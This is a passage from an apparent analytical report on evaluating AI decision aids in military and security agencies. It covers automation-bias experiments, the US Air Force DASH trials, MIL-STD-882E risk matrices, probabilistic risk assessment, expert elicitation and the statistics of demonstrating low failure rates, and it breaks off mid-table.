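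Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, whereas this made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs. Responding to evidence of testing is generally sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. An agency that exaggerates to its staff how thoroughly a system was tested could lead careful people to rely on the system too much.

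The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It couldn't detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Omissions may be the larger danger for a tool that ranks or flags reports.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, the participants were cadets answering a 12-minute survey for a small course credit, so the results may not apply to analysts or officers at work.

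### Evidence from civilian experiments

Far more evidence comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of which used older, non-generative AI. It compared each pairing of a human and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pairing did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary). Pairings did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, but they outperformed both when the human was better than the AI.

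The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), drawing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people working alone. But only 171 of the comparisons also included AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

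The two reviews agree that AI usually helps people, but that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would alone. In the newer review, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were. That fits the earlier finding, because weak performers have more to gain from a strong system and also more chances to overrule it wrongly. People and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of the task, but the researchers caution that other features of those experiments might explain this.

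For a security agency, the average effect is a poor forecast for any particular unit, because about 93 per cent of the variation between the experiments reflected real differences rather than chance. The newer review mixes gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, and excludes unpublished work. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. Despite these limitations, the review's main finding is more credible because it matches that of the 2024 review, which used an almost entirely different set of studies.

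### Speed and errors

Gains in speed can hide a rise in errors. Suppose a team handles 40 reports an hour with a 5 per cent error rate. With an AI system it handles 100 an hour with an 8 per cent error rate. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per hour | 40 | 100 |
| Error rate | 5% | 8% |
| Correct reports per hour | 38 | 92 |
| Errors per hour | 2 | 8 |

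With the system, the team's correct output more than doubles and its errors quadruple. The team produces 54 more correct reports and 6 more errors an hour, so the system is worth having only if an error does less than nine times as much harm as a correct report does good. That may be true of routine translation, but not of reports that name people for arrest.

The team could also use the system to do the same work faster. The team would finish its usual 40 reports in 24 minutes, with about 3 errors, and have 36 minutes left to look for them. Whether it ends up with fewer than the 2 errors it made without the system depends on how many it catches.

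More output also gives reviewers more to check. A supervisor who can review 40 reports an hour can check everything the unaided team produces, but only 40 of the 100 reports it produces with AI. The other 60 will contain about 5 errors that nobody has looked for. An evaluator who reports a gain in speed should therefore also report the number of errors per hour and how many of them get past review. This applies equally to claims about the speed of targeting systems such as Maven.

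### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each of the three 2025 experiments, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI tools |
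|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | No absolute figures | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, July | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September | Draw up courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Under 1 minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

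These figures come from Air Force officials. The service evaluated the DASH-3 plans itself and doesn't say in its accounts whether the scorers knew which plans came from machines. It appears not to have published the underlying data, the number of participants or the number of options scored.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews in DASH-1 first worked through a scenario unaided and then did a similar one with the new tools. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. A sevenfold gain is probably too large for practice alone to explain, but the order of the tests makes it impossible to separate the effect of practice from that of the tools. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme at the time, said that machine errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error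 rate, three times as many valid solutions would have come with three times as many invalid ones.

Official accounts of DASH-2 differ in emphasis. The Department of War announced in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that the tools were as accurate as people and generated 30 times more options. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiment, said that the AI-generated options "weren't necessarily completely viable", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He told The War Zone that some plans called for a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, a mistake that takes some expertise to catch.

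Both descriptions could be accurate, because the tools produced so many plans. The Department of War said that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that one tool's recommendations were 70 per cent valid. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. A commander needs one good plan for each problem, so the time it takes to find it is a better measure of usefulness than the number of plans generated.

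The most striking comparison comes from DASH-3. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent for typical human performance. Seven teams took part, and the best of several results is partly luck. For example, if seven tools each produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time and the Air Force scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 97 per cent. Luck would matter much less with hundreds of plans per tool.

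The human score may also be unusually low. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported that the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said the organisers had deliberately taken participants beyond their normal training. After reading about 20 pages of briefing documents, people trained mainly in air operations had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing data so that its software could use it. The experiment was a fair test of who copes better with a mass of unfamiliar information, which does happen in war, but it is weak evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work.

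The DVIDS account gives figures for people and for machines but none for people working with machines. One participant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that the pairing might do well. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*, Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, predicted that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. The civilian evidence points the other way on average. If a tool produces viable plans 97 per cent of the time, a planner who is right half the time could easily make them worse. Only a trial comparing people alone, machines alone and the two together could settle the matter.

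Later experiments have not yet settled the question. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork in a May 2026 follow-up, but the analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Executive Gov) reported that a Space Force officer led a joint crew at another DASH event and that researchers collected workload data. Lower workload is useful, but it doesn't show that decisions improve.

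### Learning, loss of skill and real operations

Short trials can understate how much a system will eventually help its users. The DASH crews had years of practice with their existing methods and at most two weeks with the new tools. Participants said their trust grew as they gained experience. That growth is good only if they also got better at spotting bad plans, so an evaluator should measure over-reliance and under-reliance again after several months.

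Longer use can also erode the skills people need to work alone or to check the system. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues does not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. None of the military experiments described here lasted long enough to measure these effects.

Loss of skill can make a system look more useful than it is. In the earlier example, an intelligence unit's analysts found 20 relevant reports a day unaided and 35 with a ranking tool. If after two years with the tool they would find only 14 without it, a new comparison would put the tool's usefulness at 21 reports a day instead of 15, although the tool is no better and the unit has become more vulnerable to losing it. The agency can detect this by regularly testing its analysts without the tool and comparing their results with the original baseline, or with those of a group that has kept working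 unaided.

Exercises also differ from operations in ways that affect how people use advice. DASH-3 ran on unclassified approximations of military data, because approval to connect new software to classified networks can take months. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves. Breaking Defense notes that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. A faster draft may therefore wait longer for the next step. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

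People in an exercise also know they are testing a new system, and may watch it more closely than they would on an ordinary night shift. Over-reliance can grow as a system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more over-reliance errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Tests in which half the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how often people will accept a rare error from a system they have come to trust.

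Measuring that rate in service is slow, because a system that is right 98 per cent of the time makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. An agency can plant extra errors to get more data, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them. But if it plants too many, users will notice that the system is less reliable and check it more carefully, and the test will no longer measure how they normally behave.

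## How is residual risk turned into a number?

An agency that relies on people to catch a system's mistakes can measure how often those people miss one. To turn that rate into an estimate of residual risk, the agency also has to work out how often the other safeguards would fail at the same time and how much harm would follow.

The US military records the result using MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense safety standard. Safety staff give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, then look up the combination in a table called a risk matrix. The 2012 edition remains in force with one amendment, Change 1 of September 2023. The changes listed in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) include a definition of civilian harm, but none alters the matrix. A new edition may follow. DeLuca and Vega, two Pentagon officials, told a conference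 in October 2024 that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement issued in May.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

A hazard belongs in a severity category if the mishap could cause any one of the harms listed for that category. The standard also has criteria for environmental damage, which are not in the table.

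| Severity | Death or injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

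The main text describes the probability levels in words. "Occasional", for example, means "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". An optional appendix adds the numerical bands shown in the matrix below.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
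| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard there.

The "remote" band is far wider than its neighbours. According to slides from a 2005 National Defense Industrial Association conference, a committee chose the numbers and had too few levels to lower the probability tenfold each time, so it skipped from one in a thousand to one in a million. The latter figure came from work on munitions and seemed unattainable.

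### How a safeguard moves a hazard

In the earlier example of the ranking tool and the unfamiliar dialect, a daily check of low-ranked reports cut the unit's missed warnings from one a year to one every ten years. Suppose every missed warning leads to a fatal attack, so the severity is catastrophic. The check's effect on the risk level then depends on how the unit expresses the probability. The standard's appendix allows many denominators, including years of service, flight hours and missile firings. The unit receives 1,000 reports a day, or 365,000 a year.

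| Probability measured per | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 (frequent, High) | 0.1 (frequent, High) |
| Report received | 2.7 in a million (remote, Serious) | 0.27 in a million (improbable, Medium) |

The danger is the same in both rows. Someone who wanted the tool approved could choose the second row, and the standard would require only that the programme document its numerical definitions. An agency should therefore set the denominator before it assesses any safeguards. Risk per year of operation is harder to misread than risk per report.

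The standard also ranks safeguards by how effective they tend to be. Choosing a different design that removes the hazard ranks first, followed in order by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered devices that interrupt the chain of events, and warning devices. Procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone against catastrophic or critical hazards. The unit's daily check is a procedure, whereas software that automatically sent every message in an unfamiliar dialect to a linguist would be an engineered device and would still work when the analysts were too busy to do the check.

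### Software control categories

The Department of Defense's standard combines severity with the degree of control that the software has. This gives an index from 1 to 5, which sets how thoroughly the programme must examine the software. The department doesn't expect programmes to estimate a probability of failure for software as they would for a pump, because software is usually written for one application and so has no history of failures to draw on.

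| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or tells an operator to act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone or something else to complete a command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent protections | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
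| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap doesn't require the operator to act | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Index 2 does not require analysis of the code, and index 3 does not require analysis of the code or design. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing. If a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The corresponding levels for indices 2, 3 and 4 are Serious, Medium and Low.

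Category 3 assumes several independent protections. A tool that recommends targets for a person to approve can appear to qualify, but a tired operator who accepts nearly every recommendation provides little independent protection. If measurements of over-reliance show that people rarely reject wrong advice, the agency should place the tool in category 2 or even 1, regardless of what the procedure manual says about human approval.

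The required analyses suit conventional software better than AI. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned from data. A speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

### Cox's objections to risk matrices

The risk analyst Tony Cox analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

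The bands in MIL-STD-882E allow both errors. Take three hazards with invented figures:

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in a million | $10 million | $20 | Serious |
| B | 900 in a million | $10 million | $9,000 | Serious |
| C | 900 in a million | $9 million | $8,100 | Medium |

Hazards A and B have the same rating although B's expected loss is 450 times larger. Hazard C's expected loss is about 400 times A's, but its rating is lower than A's. The top severity category also has no ceiling, so a mishap that kills one person and one that kills ten thousand are both rated catastrophic.

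Cox also showed that using a matrix can be worse than picking hazards at random when severe hazards are rare and common ones are mild. Suppose that severity and probability each run from 0 to 1, and that a matrix rates a hazard high if both exceed 0.5, low if neither does, and medium otherwise. If the two numbers always add up to 0.75, a hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a probability of 0.35 is rated low, and its risk (severity times probability) is 0.14. One with a severity of 0.15 and a probability of 0.6 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.09. On these assumptions every low-rated hazard is a greater risk than every medium-rated one, so an agency that started with the medium-rated hazards would be dealing with the smaller risks first.

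For the same reasons, Cox warned against using the ratings to decide how to spend money on safeguards. Reducing the probability of a catastrophic mishap from 1,100 to 900 in a million lowers its rating from High to Serious, but a much larger reduction, from 900 to 2 in a million, leaves the rating unchanged.

Defenders of matrices reply that matrices are meant to give staff a quick way to separate the hazards that need attention from those that don't. Early in a programme, estimates are often too rough to support anything finer. MIL-STD-882E mostly uses its ratings to sort hazards, since the ratings determine who must accept the risk. Expected loss also isn't the only reasonable measure, because a government may care more about a small chance of mass casualties than about frequent minor damage with the same expected loss.

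A risk matrix can sort hazards if someone looks more closely at those near a boundary. But it can't show how much risk a safeguard removes, which an agency needs to know to compare that reduction with the usefulness lost by adding the safeguard.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how likely a mishap is by breaking it into steps. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation, according to Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. In a nuclear plant, engineers calculate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage the reactor core, then add safety measures at the critical points. Regulators can also use such estimates to set numerical limits. US aviation rules require that failures which would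 prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert that to once in about 114,000 years of flying by a single aircraft.

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to find the probability of its outcome, then multiplies by the number of initiating events to find how often that outcome will happen.

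A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome to its possible causes. If the outcome requires several causes together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each cause is absent and subtracts the result from 1. When the causes are unlikely, this is close to adding their probabilities.

In an invented example, a watch-list tool screens 10,000 innocent people and wrongly matches 1 per cent of them. A reviewer catches 90 per cent of the wrong matches, and a second check follows.

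| Stage | Second check independent | Second check uses the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people screened | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly matched by the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the reviewer | 10 | 10 |
| Left after the second check | 1 | 5 |

If the second check also catches 90 per cent of the ten innocent people the reviewer missed, whatever the reason for the miss, one remains wrongly flagged. But if both checks rely on the same record, the second might catch only half of them, leaving five. An agency that assumed the checks were independent would then underestimate the number of people wrongly flagged by a factor of five.

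### Safeguards that fail together

When an analyst multiplies probabilities along a path, each one must account for what has already happened. The probability that both checks fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. In the example, that is 10 per cent times 50 per cent, or 5 per cent. Multiplying the two checks' separate failure rates gives 1 per cent, which is right only if their failures are unrelated.

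A fault tree of the reviewer's misses can explain the difference. Suppose that in 4.4 of the 100 wrong matches, the record wrongly gives the innocent person the suspect's date of birth, so neither check can catch the error. In another 5.6, the reviewer overlooks a visible discrepancy, and the second check catches 90 per cent of these. About five wrong matches therefore get past both checks.

A third check that uses the same record would only reduce the number from 5 to about 4.5, although an agency that assumed the checks were independent would expect it to fall to 0.1. A fingerprint comparison would help much more because it doesn't depend on the faulty record. How well a set of safeguards works therefore depends less on how many there are than on whether the same fault can defeat them all.

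A Bayesian network is a more flexible way to represent such links. It is a diagram in which each circle stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. Here, arrows run from "record is faulty" to the failure of each check. Murray and colleagues recommend such networks for systems in which events depend on one another. An analyst can also use them to update an estimate as evidence arrives. Before anyone checks a wrong match, the probability that the record is faulty is 4.4 per cent. If both checks miss the error, it rises to 89 per cent (4.4 of the 5 remaining cases). An appeals officer who is told that two people have already confirmed the match should therefore look for a different record rather than be reassured by the confirmations.

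Measuring dependence takes a lot of data. The agency has to give both checks the same wrong matches and count how many of the first check's misses the second one catches. Collecting 100 misses by the first check would require about 1,000 wrong matches, which would mean screening about 100,000 innocent people. If the second check caught 50 of the 100, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. A small trial may contain only two or three misses by the first check, which is too few to show whether the checks are independent.

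### Why AI is hard to break into parts

An engineer can model a power grid by drawing its generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a neural network has no comparable parts. Its decision rules are opaque, come from training rather than a designer, and can change with fine-tuning or a new release. A general-purpose system may also fail in ways that nobody has put in the tree.

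An agency can still apply PRA to the process around the model. The watch-list example treats the tool as a single component with a measured 1 per cent error rate and models only the checks that follow. This works well for a narrow tool if its error rate has been measured on people like those it will screen. It works less well for a language model that can perform thousands of tasks, because the analyst must first work out which harms to look for.

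### Searching widely for hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a framework mainly to address that problem. They designed it for general-purpose AI and chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors start by examining four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances (the inputs, tools and access that let it act), and the areas of life it could affect. A five-level taxonomy breaks these aspects down into individual hazards. The hazards it lists are only examples, so assessors must add any others that apply to their own system.

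Three exercises help assessors do this. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For a digital assistant that summarises reports, they might suppose it had the widest access it could realistically get, including permission to order new collection. A mistaken summary could then redirect a satellite. In competence-incompetence analysis, they look for harms that arise both when a system does something well and when it fails. Without making any errors, the assistant might give a junior analyst a complete picture that the analyst wasn't cleared to see. In the third exercise, they consider how risks from different aspects could combine.

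Assessors then trace the path from each hazard to the harm, working both forwards and backwards and recording how the risk could grow on the way, for instance if an opponent exploits it. Murray and colleagues report that the framework suggests the following formula for the likelihood of a harmful scenario:

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if the capability exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

The assessors choose likelihood and severity from broad bands, with severity ranging from marginal to globally catastrophic. Reference examples help different people judge consistently, and the assessors document their assumptions at each step. A workbook combines the results into a report card for developers, evaluators and regulators. Each scenario receives one of ten risk levels.

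The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but multiplying them produces very wide ranges. If assessors put the first probability between 10 and 100 per cent, and the second and third between 1 and 10 per cent each, the product lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. In MIL-STD-882E that range runs from "remote" to the bottom of "probable", so a catastrophic hazard could be either Serious or High. The framework is therefore more useful for finding hazards that nobody had considered than for measuring how much a particular safeguard reduces the risk. Because its output is also a matrix of broad bands, Cox's objections apply to it too.

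### Estimating annual damage

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, aim for more precise results. Their method has six steps.

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
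3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a benchmark test.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model achieved a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The third step gives the method a baseline, so its results describe the risk that AI adds instead of the total risk of attack. An illustration with invented numbers shows how small changes can add up:

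| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of entering the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of reaching the data | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of getting the data out | 25% | 30% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected annual damage | $40 million | about $130 million |

The expected damage more than triples, even though no single factor rises by more than half. An evaluator who tested only whether the AI model helped attackers enter a network would have seen a modest improvement, from 50 to 60 per cent.

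In practice, experts give a range for each factor instead of a single number. Analysts combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of possible annual damage.

Suppose the experts are 90 per cent sure that, without AI, each of four factors (attackers, attempts, overall chance of success, and damage) lies between a third of their central estimate and three times it. If their errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for annual damage runs from about $4 million to $360 million. If their errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because they rely on the same intelligence assessment, the range runs from about $0.5 million to $3.2 billion. A simulation that assumes independent errors would give too narrow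 a range in this second case. The watch-list calculation had a similar flaw because it left out the shared record.

The average result is also higher than the median. In the case with unrelated errors, half the simulated results fall below $40 million, but a few very large losses raise the average to about $98 million. A decision-maker who receives only the $40 million figure would underestimate the expected damage by more than half.

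Murray and colleagues applied their method to cyber attacks that use language models, and left the detailed models and results to a companion paper. The figures in their methodology paper, such as 90 per cent confidence that annual damage will exceed $1 billion, illustrate the kind of claim the method could support. They describe the method as validated by extensive use in this field, but acknowledge that data on harm from AI are too scarce for much empirical validation. Their work so far therefore shows that the calculation can be done, but not that its results are accurate.

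Both frameworks mainly cover how general-purpose AI could harm society, often when attackers use it. A security agency could use either to assess the threats it faces. To assess its own systems, it would have to write different scenarios, such as a foreign intelligence service feeding false reports to the agency's ranking tool.

### Asking experts for probabilities

When there are too few failures to count, analysts ask experts to estimate the risk. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first studies the question and answers it privately. The group then sees all the answers and discusses why they differ. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and a facilitator combines these, usually by averaging. The private rounds make it harder for a senior or confident member to sway the others, and the discussion often reveals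 that people had understood the question differently.

The way the facilitator combines the experts' answers can change the result. If one expert puts the probability of a mishap at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together) is 1 in 1,000. Neither method is obviously right, so the agency should choose one before it sees the answers. It should also report both estimates, because a decision-maker may want to know why they differ by a factor of 100.

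Analysts can score experts by testing them on questions whose answers are known or soon will be. An expert is well calibrated if events they consider 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

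When an expert estimates quantities, analysts count how often the true value falls within the expert's range. If an expert gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 test questions, about 18 should contain the right answer. If only 11 do, the expert is overconfident, as experts often are. An expert could also score well by giving very wide ranges, so Roger Cooke's method rewards narrow ranges as well as accurate ones and gives the best performers more weight in the final estimate.

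These scores are least informative for events that have never happened. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. But the 24 successful flights before the accident were too few to show which estimate was better, because even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79 per cent.

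Good scores on test questions offer limited help, because an expert who is well calibrated about ordinary cyber attacks may be poorly calibrated about a new kind of attack. Breaking the event into familiar steps can improve the estimate, since there will be data on some steps even if the whole sequence has never occurred. But the estimate still leaves out any path the analysts didn't imagine, and an opponent may look for those paths.

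Few people are experts in both AI and a particular security threat, and secrecy reduces the number further. Murray and colleagues are exploring using language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. This could make estimates cheaper and quicker to update. For an unprecedented event, though, agreement between the models and the experts would be weak evidence that either is right, because the experts' estimates have never been tested and the models may have learned from what the same experts wrote.

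## How much testing shows that a serious failure is rare?

An agency that doubts its experts' estimates can run the system many times and count the failures. If failures are rare, the test may produce none, and the agency then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be. Statisticians answer with an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level.

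### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that one result gives no information about the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials.

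If one failure occurs, the agency instead finds the p at which the chance of zero or one failure is 5 per cent. The bound is then about 4.74/n, and it rises with each further failure.

| Failures seen | 95% bound | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 |

A test plan that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it often rejects good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. If the agency plans 47,400 trials and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting that system falls to 8 per cent.

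A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. The intelligence unit in the earlier example receives 365,000 reports a year, so that rate would mean about 36 failures a year. To show that the tool fails less than once a year, the unit would need about 1.1 million failure-free trials.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound. An agency that tested 100 systems, all slightly worse than its limit, would expect to approve about five of them.

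### Trials that resemble one another

Images from one drone flight share the same weather, light, camera and ground. If the system misses a vehicle in one of them, it will probably miss it in the next, so 100 such images are worth fewer than 100 independent trials. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many they are worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose an agency tests a system on 30,000 images, 100 from each of 300 flights, and finds no failures.

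| Correlation (r) | Effective sample | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 15,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

More images from the same flights would barely help. The effective sample cannot exceed the number of flights divided by r. With 300 flights and an r of 0.1, that limit is 3,000, so no number of images per flight can support a bound below 1 in 1,000. With ten images per flight, the agency would need 5,700 flights to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

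The formula is an approximation, and r is hard to estimate from a test with no failures because the agency can't see whether failures cluster. The agency can look at how an earlier version's failures were grouped, or at whether the system's low-confidence answers tend to come from the same flights. If it has neither kind of evidence, the cautious choice is to count flights instead of images.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats the correlation between tests as uncertain and finds, surprisingly, that seeing some failures can allow confidence in a low failure rate to keep growing. This is probably because a long run without failures might be the same easy case repeated many times, whereas a few failures scattered among many successes are evidence that the tests differ from one another.

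### Several estimates at once

In an example from Ish and colleagues, a system labels 72 of 100 tank images correctly. Their error bars show that its true accuracy might be anywhere between 62.5 and 80 per cent, so an agency should check that the system would be worth having at both ends of that range.

The more estimates an agency makes, the more likely it is that at least one is misleading. If a system identifies ten types of tank, and the error bars on each accuracy estimate have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, the chance that at least one set misses it is as much as 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The best and worst scores are especially likely to be misleading.

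The usual remedy is to require more confidence in each estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten bounds hold, the agency can require 99.5 per cent confidence in each. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 5.3, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 53,000 trials without a failure for each type of tank, or 530,000 in all.

Repeated attempts at the same test cause a similar problem. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 30,000-trial test, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. A vendor who reports only the successful attempt could mislead the agency even if the report is accurate. The agency should therefore ask for the results of every test, including abandoned ones.

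### Very high reliability

Testing becomes impractical at the failure rates that some industries require. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no view about a program and watches it run for some time without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is:

time already run / (time already run + t)

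A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure.

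| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
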